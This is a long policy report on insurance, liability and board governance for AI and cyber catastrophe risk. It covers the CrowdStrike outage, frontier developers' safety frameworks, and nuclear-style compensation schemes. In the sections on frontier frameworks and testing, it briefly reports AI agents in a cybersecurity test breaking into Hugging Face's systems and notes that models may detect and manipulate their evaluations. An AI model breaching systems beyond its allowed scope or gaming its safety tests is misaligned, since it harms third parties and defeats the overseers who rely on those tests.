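A longer CrowdStrike outage would have cost insurers disproportionately more. If a company loses $1 million an hour and its policy pays only for time after the first eight hours, a 10-hour outage produces a $2 million claim and a 72-hour outage produces a $64 million claim. The second outage lasts about 7 times as long, but the insurer pays 32 times as much, unless the claim exceeds the policy limit. The small claims from CrowdStrike are therefore weak evidence about a shared AI failure that takes days to fix.

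A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible. Guy Carpenter was more concerned about how often such events happened. It counted five of these small catastrophes, which it called "Kitty Cats", since May 2023, including a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments. It calculated that several in one contract year could add more than 10% to the industry's loss ratio. Only an annual cap would protect an insurer from such a series.

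### Why estimates of large losses differ

Modellers disagreed about the cost of the CrowdStrike outage even after it had happened. Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, CyberCube $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guidewire's Cyence $1 billion to $3 billion. The estimates differed partly because Cyence measured economic damage, while the other two measured insured losses. They also depended on how many policies covered accidental outages and how quickly each customer recovered, which nobody knew precisely.

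CyberCube thought the outage might have caused the largest insured loss from a single event in 20 years of explicit cyber cover, but it also expected losses of that size once every two to six years. Both can be true because the market was far smaller for most of those 20 years, so the industry's past losses are a poor guide to the losses it now faces.

Estimates of extreme losses are harder to compare. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a scenario in which malicious email spreads worldwide and causes $85 billion to $193 billion of economic damage. If insurers paid the same share of the damage as they did for WannaCry, the lower figure would cost them about $1 billion. If they paid the same share as for NotPetya, the higher figure would cost them about $58 billion, almost four times the world's annual cyber premiums. Most of that difference comes from what the contracts cover, which insurers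 could check, rather than from the size of the attack.

Guy Carpenter found that commercial models' estimates differed more for medium-sized losses than for extreme ones. No insurer has yet suffered an extreme cyber loss that could be used to check the models, so the estimates for extreme losses may be closer only because the models' makers started from similar assumptions.

Britain's PRA found similar problems in 2022 when it stress-tested 54 insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates. Insurers were uncertain how likely ransomware attacks, data leaks and cloud outages were, and some of their cyber policies had ambiguous wording, according to Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response*. Insurers can clarify the wording because they write the policies, but they cannot resolve the uncertainty by themselves. When the PRA ran its live test four years later, their estimates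 of cyber losses still differed considerably.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer that cannot price a risk may still be able to reduce it. It can refuse customers with poor security, charge them more, or pay for experts who limit the damage after an attack. If this works for cyber risk, insurers might also push companies to use AI agents more carefully.

In 2018, the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh described cyber insurers as "compliance managers" that help businesses prevent breaches and respond to them. But in a later study that drew on 60 interviews, Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded that insurers' new data and scanning tools had a largely symbolic effect on security.

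Josephine Wolff's history of the industry, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), also concludes that cyber insurance has not improved security. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore argued in 2020 that market conditions limit what insurers can achieve. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

Insurers also learn less from attacks than they could. Daniel Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing detailed reports, because the victim's opponents might obtain them in a lawsuit. The victim avoids some legal risk, but neither its insurer nor anyone else gets a full account of what went wrong.

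Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much earlier if they had agreed on minimum standards. That might have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Insurers now commonly ask for multi-factor authentication, and in 2021 some large insurers formed a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data.

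The Geneva Association (2026) is more positive and says the evidence suggests that insurers pay claims and influence their customers' security. It cites a global study in which 92% of the incidents that customers reported fell within their cover. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of only 28% for the share of an insured business's losses that insurance covers in the average breach. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of incidents and the second is a share of losses. If a company loses $10 million and its insurer pays $2.8 million, the incident still counts as covered.

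None of this settles whether insurance itself makes companies safer. Insured companies may have better security because insurers demanded it, because insurers rejected companies with weak security, or because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance. The strongest evidence for insurers' influence is that many came to require basic security controls as a condition of cover, but only after ransomware had caused heavy losses.

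### A cheaper market with a growing threat

Cyber premiums worldwide reached nearly $15 billion in 2024, up 7% from the year before, according to the American insurance regulators' *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (NAIC, 2025). Trout and colleagues now put them at about $16 billion, half of which insurers pass on to reinsurers. In the United States, premiums fell for the first time, by 7% to $9.14 billion, while the number of policies hardly changed and claims rose by almost 40% in number. Competition lowers prices for customers, but it also makes it harder for insurers to insist on precautions.

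S&P Global (2025) reports that insurers' boards worry particularly about a single supplier causing many claims, as in the ransomware attack on MUSE, a system airlines use to check in passengers. CyberCube's William Altman described the result as many small and medium-sized claims spread across dozens of insurers. This affects reinsurers most, because they may cover many of those insurers at once. Intelligent Insurer's *Hidden accumulation is reshaping casualty and cyber underwriting* reported in October 2026 that reinsurers increasingly want to check how a new contract would add to their accumulated exposure before signing it.

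Claims data on supplier failures have so far been less alarming. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (June 2026) reported figures from the broker Willis in which attacks through suppliers made up 42% of ransomware reports but only 5% of the cost. A direct attack therefore cost about 14 times as much on average. But an average per customer is little help in estimating the total loss from an attack that reaches 4,000 customers in the same week.

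Insurers can also pass extreme losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay. Artemis, a news site that covers these deals, did not expect the CrowdStrike outage to trigger any of the cyber bonds then in force, even if insured losses reached $1.5 billion. The bonds protect insurers from much larger events but leave them to pay for a series of medium-sized ones.

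### AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. That ability could change both how often a cyber insurer's customers suffer attacks and how many suffer them at once.

Past claims may be a poor guide to future losses if AI makes attacks less expensive. The average ransom payment in Willis's data was $1.5 million. An attack with a 1% chance of earning that much is profitable on average only if it costs the criminals less than $15,000. If AI cut the cost of attacking a small company from $30,000 to $3,000, criminals would have a reason to attack thousands of companies they used to ignore, and insurers would have seen no sign of this in those companies' past claims.

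Defenders can use the same models. UK Finance (2026), a trade body, summarises evidence from the Bank of England's July financial stability report. Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them, across 281 projects. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which normally publishes fewer than five official notices of flaws a month, published 26 in May. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute found that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human input, but did not show that they could reliably break into well-defended systems.

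Fixing flaws faster creates another risk for insurers. Customers that must install more updates in less time have less chance to test them, and the CrowdStrike outage began with an update from a security company. But customers that wait stay open to attack for longer. An insurer that requires every customer to install updates within a day might reduce ordinary claims while making one enormous claim more likely.

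UK Finance also cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best models. Most insurance policies last a year. Before a policy expires, criminals may therefore have tools that only a few companies had when the insurer set the price.

In June, Willis found that AI was making existing threats worse but was not a separate cause of claims. That was only two months after Mythos, too soon for its effect to appear in claims.

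### How AI risk differs from cyber risk

Insurers of AI agents face several of the problems that cyber insurers faced in 2017. Most of their exposure is silent, many of their customers depend on the same few suppliers, and an exclusion based on the cause of a loss may be hard to enforce. They also have less capacity than cyber insurers had. The highest limit on a standalone AI policy is $50 million. Verisk reports about $100 million for the policies behind the large cyber losses of 2013 and 2014. By 2017 some companies had $500 million of cyber cover.

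AI may be harder to separate from other insurance than cyber was. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* argues that AI is hard to exclude cleanly, and that falling prices make liability insurers reluctant to try. A company can list its computer systems, but it may use AI in hiring, design, customer service and legal work, each covered by a different policy. Early court rulings have also held businesses that use AI liable more often than its developers, which adds to the risk for insurers of ordinary businesses.

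AI can also cause bodily harm, which has been rare in cyber insurance. The New Jersey court noted no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone, but Trout and colleagues point to wrongful-death lawsuits over AI since 2025. A limit on coverage for lost business would not protect an insurer from those claims, which may fall under its liability policies.

AI insurers may find it easier to share data than cyber insurers have. Cyber insurers have been reluctant to share data that could help attackers or reveal private information. Trout and colleagues argue that much of the useful data about AI, such as how often a model invents facts, carries neither risk. This data also becomes outdated within months, so an insurer gives up less by sharing it.

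However, AI failures can be much harder to notice. CrowdStrike's faulty update left millions of computers showing blue error screens, and the company withdrew it quickly. A faulty AI agent may appear to work normally while it approves bad loans or sends out wrong invoices. An eight-hour waiting period would do little to limit the insurer's loss if nobody discovered the error for six months.

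## What limits can a company board set?

An insurer limits its losses through its contracts, but a company's board can act more directly by deciding what the company's AI systems may do. A company that uses AI mainly needs to protect its own money and customers. A frontier developer's models can also harm people who have no connection with the company, so its board needs a different kind of limit.

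### Risk appetite at a company that uses AI

A risk appetite statement sets out how much of each kind of risk a board will accept in pursuit of the company's aims. A useful statement names the largest acceptable loss and turns it into limits that managers can measure. A statement that the company has "a low appetite for AI risk" is almost useless, because managers can't tell when they have broken it. The insurer Axa XL has argued that AI risk is now existential for businesses and should not be left to technology or compliance staff alone, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI poses existential risk for enterprise organisations*.

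A reverse stress test can supply the numbers, and ICAEW, a British accountancy body, has published guidance to help companies run one.

Suppose a distributor of medical supplies uses AI agents from one supplier to run its 20 critical processes, such as taking orders and scheduling deliveries. Its lenders can demand their money back if it loses $70 million in a year, and its largest customers can leave after ten days without deliveries. Either would put the company out of business. The board therefore allows losses of up to $30 million from an AI outage and $30 million from mistaken payments by agents, and keeps the remaining $10 million in reserve. The two allowances together must stay below $70 million because a corrupted model could cause both losses at once. ICAEW recommends looking for such combinations of smaller problems.

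Each process costs the company $500,000 for every day it stops.

| Critical processes on one supplier | Cost of an outage per day | Days until the company has lost $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 million | 3 |
| 12 | $6 million | 5 |
| 7 | $3.5 million | 8.6 |
| 5 | $2.5 million | 12 (customers can leave after 10) |

Managers believe they could move the work to another supplier, or back to people, in four days. The board assumes eight, because the failed supplier's other customers would be trying to switch in the same week. To survive eight days, the company can rely on one supplier for at most seven of its processes, or 35%. The board also requires a yearly drill to show that staff can restore each process in four days.

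The largest payment an agent may make alone depends on how quickly people would notice a fraud. If agents make up to 200 payments a day and staff check the accounts every three days, an attacker who took control of the agents could send 600 payments before anyone noticed. Keeping the total loss to $30 million would then require a limit of $50,000 per payment. With daily checks, the limit could be $150,000. Either limit fails if the attacker can make the agents send more payments, so the board also needs a ceiling on the daily total, which would be $10 million with checks every three days.

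The board has not estimated the probability of an outage or a fraud, but it has guessed how long each would last. It also has to decide whether the limits are worth their cost. An eight-day outage would cost $80 million, enough to ruin the company. Moving 13 processes to other suppliers would cut that to $28 million. If the move costs $1.3 million a year, it pays for itself on average when the annual chance of such an outage is above 2.5%.

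### Limits based on what a model can do

A dollar limit is of little use to a frontier developer's board, because a model might help someone kill thousands of people and the company might never pay for it. Frontier developers have instead adopted conditional rules. If tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, the company must apply particular safeguards or stop.

People can accept a rule that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities even if they disagree widely about when a model will have those abilities, as long as they agree on which ones would be dangerous. A sceptic who expects no model to have such an ability for decades thinks the promise will be little burden, while someone who expects one next year thinks the safeguards will be ready in time.

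*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use a model to kill more than 50 people. Aviation regulators similarly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. But if one director puts the chance of mass murder with a model at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, they will disagree about whether the model is within the limit. A severity threshold, such as "more than 50 deaths", specifies only how bad an outcome must be to count.

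Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better founded than capability thresholds but much harder to apply reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Probability therefore matters when a company sets its capability thresholds, even if nobody has to estimate it when a test result arrives.

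### The frameworks in use in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

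In August 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical rule to Astra, a model it was developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Around the same time, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

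That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. A capability limit can therefore delay a valuable product. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. A limit on releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during testing.

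Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines "critical capability levels". One is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. Google prepares a safety case before the general release of a model at a critical level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

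Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has a similar threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point Anthropic plans closer monitoring and stronger security, but no automatic halt. Its firmer promises depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause.

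*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. But having such a condition shows little about how easily a company could avoid meeting it.

### What the boards decide

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the board mostly oversees them.

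| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal bodies that the framework does not name |
| Board's part in the judgement | Normally informed afterwards | A board committee provides oversight | None specified |
| Who reviews changes to the rules | Board must approve them | Board committee sees material changes to the framework written for regulators | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

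Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust can choose most of the company's directors. In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the power to delay releases, but the company's three announcements about Astra don't mention any decision by the board.

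A board that wanted more control could reserve some decisions for itself, such as whether to release a model at the highest capability level. But directors would need independent technical advice, or they would just be approving the executives' conclusions.

### Severity in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

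The law does not specify how likely such an incident must be, so the state could pass it without first settling the argument about probabilities. A developer must still decide what counts as foreseeable and material. The state also chose a level of harm about which there is less disagreement, since experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the chance of smaller AI disasters but not on the chance of human extinction.

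Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess these risks, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets them choose their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply, uses the law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but mentions only deaths, whereas the law also counts serious injuries. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" in its main policy for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with the legal definition in a separate document. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is meant to cover events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions.

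The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses acceptable risk more directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on capabilities, and explain how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for errors and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability of disaster.

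In response, OpenAI defined three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. To allow a margin, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, as it did with Astra. It also records what could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Google says its decisions involve some subjective analysis and balance safety with innovation. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

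### What directors owe

Many large American companies register in Delaware, whose courts have required directors to oversee serious risks since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board's attention, and they must not knowingly ignore warnings from that system. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, although it was essential to the business.

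A frontier developer's directors would be in a similar position if they never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests. But directors who receive regular reports and discuss them in good faith are unlikely to be liable, even if they accept a risk that most people would consider far too high. SB 53 makes their duty somewhat stronger, because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks and directors cannot knowingly let the company break the law.

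The duty also protects shareholders better than outsiders. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The victims' families had to bring their own claims. If a disaster harmed millions of people but cost the developer little, shareholders could recover little for the company, and the people harmed could not use this duty to sue the directors.

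Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when making decisions about safety and security. That commitment gives a public official some influence over the board, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

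### When tests miss an ability

A capability limit works only if testers find the ability before someone uses it. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Testing only one attempt can greatly understate what a model can do, because a model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic considered the risk from these omissions low and began tracking them.

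Google warns that outsiders could put much more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than Google puts into assessing them. Anthropic says that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

As models improve, it gets harder to show that they are below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. The company worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

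A developer can reduce the danger of a missed ability by setting the threshold low and assuming that a model has crossed it unless there is good evidence otherwise. This adds expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and many Astra projects had to wait for more secure systems. The company also has to decide how much doubt is enough to assume that a model has crossed the threshold, which is again partly a judgement of probability.

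### Rewriting the limits

Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk by changing an assumption, and a developer can similarly avoid a limit by rewriting it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In 2024, after completing some tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand.

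The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the more demanding safeguards into the second group. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. A commenter on the online forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

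Anthropic argues in its defence that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It had also always said it would revise the policy. Some revision is necessary, since OFHEO's unchanging model became useless for predicting mortgage defaults. But people who accepted the original rule because they disagreed about probabilities lost its protection. A sceptic could easily promise a pause when the threshold seemed far away, but the promise became hard to keep just as it began to matter.

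### When rivals don't follow

All three companies take competitors' behaviour into account. In 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). The company said it would announce any such change and check that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google considers what other publicly available models can do when judging whether its own release adds much danger.

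This reasoning is sound for one company but can fail for a whole industry. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist. Withdrawing just one model would hardly reduce the danger, so each company could conclude that it contributes almost nothing, even though the five models together create all of the danger. An insurer that looked at each policy separately would miss accumulated risk in the same way.

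Until a government or an enforceable agreement imposes common rules on all developers, a board that keeps a strict limit may lose business to one that does not. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, surpasses humans. Google recommends exceptional security for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

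### Outside assessors

Outsiders can make it harder for a company to misjudge its tests or quietly weaken its rules. Under its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously.

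Some assessors now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners stationed in a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

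These assessors can find that a test was too weak or a safeguard doesn't work, and can tell the public. Unlike bank examiners, they are not backed by a regulator that can order the company to stop. Their findings are most useful to a board that has already decided what it will do if the assessors disagree with its executives.

Boards could also make their limits harder to weaken. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can relax a rule without advance public notice. A board could instead require 90 days' notice before any limit is relaxed, and apply the change only to models whose tests have not yet begun. The company could still revise its limits, but it could not relax one at short notice for a valuable model that was about to exceed it.

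## Who bears the losses that developers and insurers cannot pay?

If a board's limits fail, a frontier model could do more harm than its developer could pay for. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't afford to pay what a court orders. The people harmed bear the rest of the loss, unless their own insurers or governments help them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm. If that harm occurs, everything the company has would cover only a tenth of it. Its shareholders don't have to pay the rest, because the law limits their loss to what they invested.

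This weakens the company's reason to be careful long before any accident. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the disaster and costs $10 billion. The break-even credence is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2%, for society, and $10 billion divided by $500 billion, or 2%, for the shareholders. If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 1%, the safeguard would be well worth the money for society, but the shareholders would still expect to lose money on it.

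Victims would probably recover less than a tenth of their losses, because a company's market value depends on the profits that investors expect, and those would probably collapse after a disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. If it failed owing victims $5 trillion and suppliers the full $800 billion, and they split the $131 billion in proportion to what each was owed, the victims would recover just over 2 cents per dollar.

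Developers' insurance would add very little. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover stops at roughly $300 million. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, promising to bear other parties' losses without limit.

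### What insurers could pay

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. It warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

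ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning is poor evidence that a disaster is likely. But the statement about insurers' capacity is easy to check against their finances.

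At the end of 2024, American property and casualty insurers held roughly $1.1 trillion of capital, and the world's reinsurers held about $700 billion. The American insurers could pay about a fifth of a $5 trillion loss if they used all of their capital, which would leave nothing for hurricanes, fires or car accidents. They would never risk that much on one event. Trout and colleagues think insurers could raise the highest limit on an AI policy from today's $50 million to billions by 2030 if they work together on data, standards and monitoring, but that would be a tiny fraction of $5 trillion.

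### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the insurance. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. Compensation for an accident at a large reactor now comes in layers.

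| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Operators of all the large reactors in the country | About $16 billion |
| Above the second | Congress decides after the accident | Not fixed |

About 95 reactors take part in the second layer. After a large accident, their operators would owe up to about $166 million for each reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. They would pay about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

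The second layer doesn't require an estimate of how likely an accident is, because operators pay only after one happens. Congress still has to choose the maximum payment and judge whether the operators could afford it. Insurers need some estimate of the probability to price the first layer, but a mistake can cost them at most $500 million per site.

No large accident has tested the arrangement. Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million, so the second layer has never been used. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. That figure includes cleaning up the plant, which Price-Anderson does not cover, but compensation alone cost several times the $16 billion available in the United States.

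### Copying the nuclear regime for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), an earlier paper by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, proposed a similar regime for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of a weapon or harm to critical infrastructure.

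Developers' liability for these events would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. It would also be exclusive, meaning only the developer would owe compensation, even if a customer or supplier had contributed to the accident. This would help with accumulation, because if a corrupted coding assistant harmed 4,000 firms and the event qualified, victims would claim on the developer's policy instead of suing thousands of separately insured businesses. But those businesses would have less reason to use the assistant carefully. Trout thinks this matters less as AI systems become more autonomous, because their users have less control over them.

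Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to insure up to the cap. Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than be more careful. Without a cap, they might be unable to afford the premiums. That is a serious objection only if less AI development would be bad, which is part of what people disagree about.

Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay by themselves. A limit of $200 billion would meet that condition for Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand, but not for a company that could raise $500 billion. The cap would reduce the amount that company stood to lose, but it would still help victims who would otherwise wait years for a bankruptcy court to divide the company's assets.

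Spreading the cost among AI developers would be harder than spreading it among nuclear plant operators. If five developers equally shared a $200 billion second layer of coverage, each would owe $40 billion after a disaster, possibly just as investors were withdrawing from all of them.

Compulsory insurance would also change whose estimate of the risk matters. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend less on precautions and move faster. An insurer would charge them according to its own estimate, so the dispute about probability would become one about the premium. Before the insurer's costs and profit, $200 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year if the insurer put the annual chance of a full loss at 1%, and $20 million if it put it at 0.01%.

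### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe happens. If a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the harm the developer had risked. The developer could still pay these damages, and the prospect of owing them would give it a reason to prevent the larger disaster. Unlike most writers on AI liability, Weil extends the argument to existential risks.

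To give the developer the right incentive, the punitive damages D should satisfy

D = (p × H) / q

where H is the harm from a catastrophe, p is its probability, and q is the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, and a near miss has a 2% chance, the court should award $250 billion. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% would calculate $2.5 billion. Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller AI disasters, so most of their disagreement would be about p.

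For human extinction, the formula sets damages that no developer could pay, even at tiny probabilities. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, the extinction of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of it would justify damages of $4 trillion for each near miss.

American courts might not allow very large punitive damages for near misses. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages would rarely be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. A near miss that caused $100 million of harm would therefore usually lead to less than $1 billion of punitive damages. There may also be no near miss before a catastrophe, and so no earlier lawsuit in which a court could award them.

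### A mutual insurer owned by developers

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its customers. Frontier developers could form one to cover catastrophes that other insurers exclude. Developers understand the technology better than ordinary insurers do, and they would want one another to be careful because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours a single specialised insurer of this kind and would bar developers from using "pure captives" instead. A captive is an insurer owned by the company it covers, so a developer using one would mostly be insuring itself.

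If members paid only after a loss, the mutual would need to know their relative riskiness but not the probability of a disaster. Suppose it has five members and regards one as twice as dangerous as each of the others. After a $60 billion loss, that member would owe $20 billion and the others $10 billion each. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1,000 could still agree on that ratio, though the developers would certainly dispute which of them was most dangerous.

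However, a mutual that collects nothing in advance depends on its members having the money after a disaster. Five companies that sell similar products and rely on the same investors would spread risk poorly among themselves. They are also competitors, so they may hesitate to show one another their systems. Regulators would also have to stop them from using the mutual to keep new companies out.

### Catastrophe bonds

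Developers could also use catastrophe bonds, like those that cover extreme cyber losses. Investors pay in before any disaster, so the payout does not depend on raising money afterwards.

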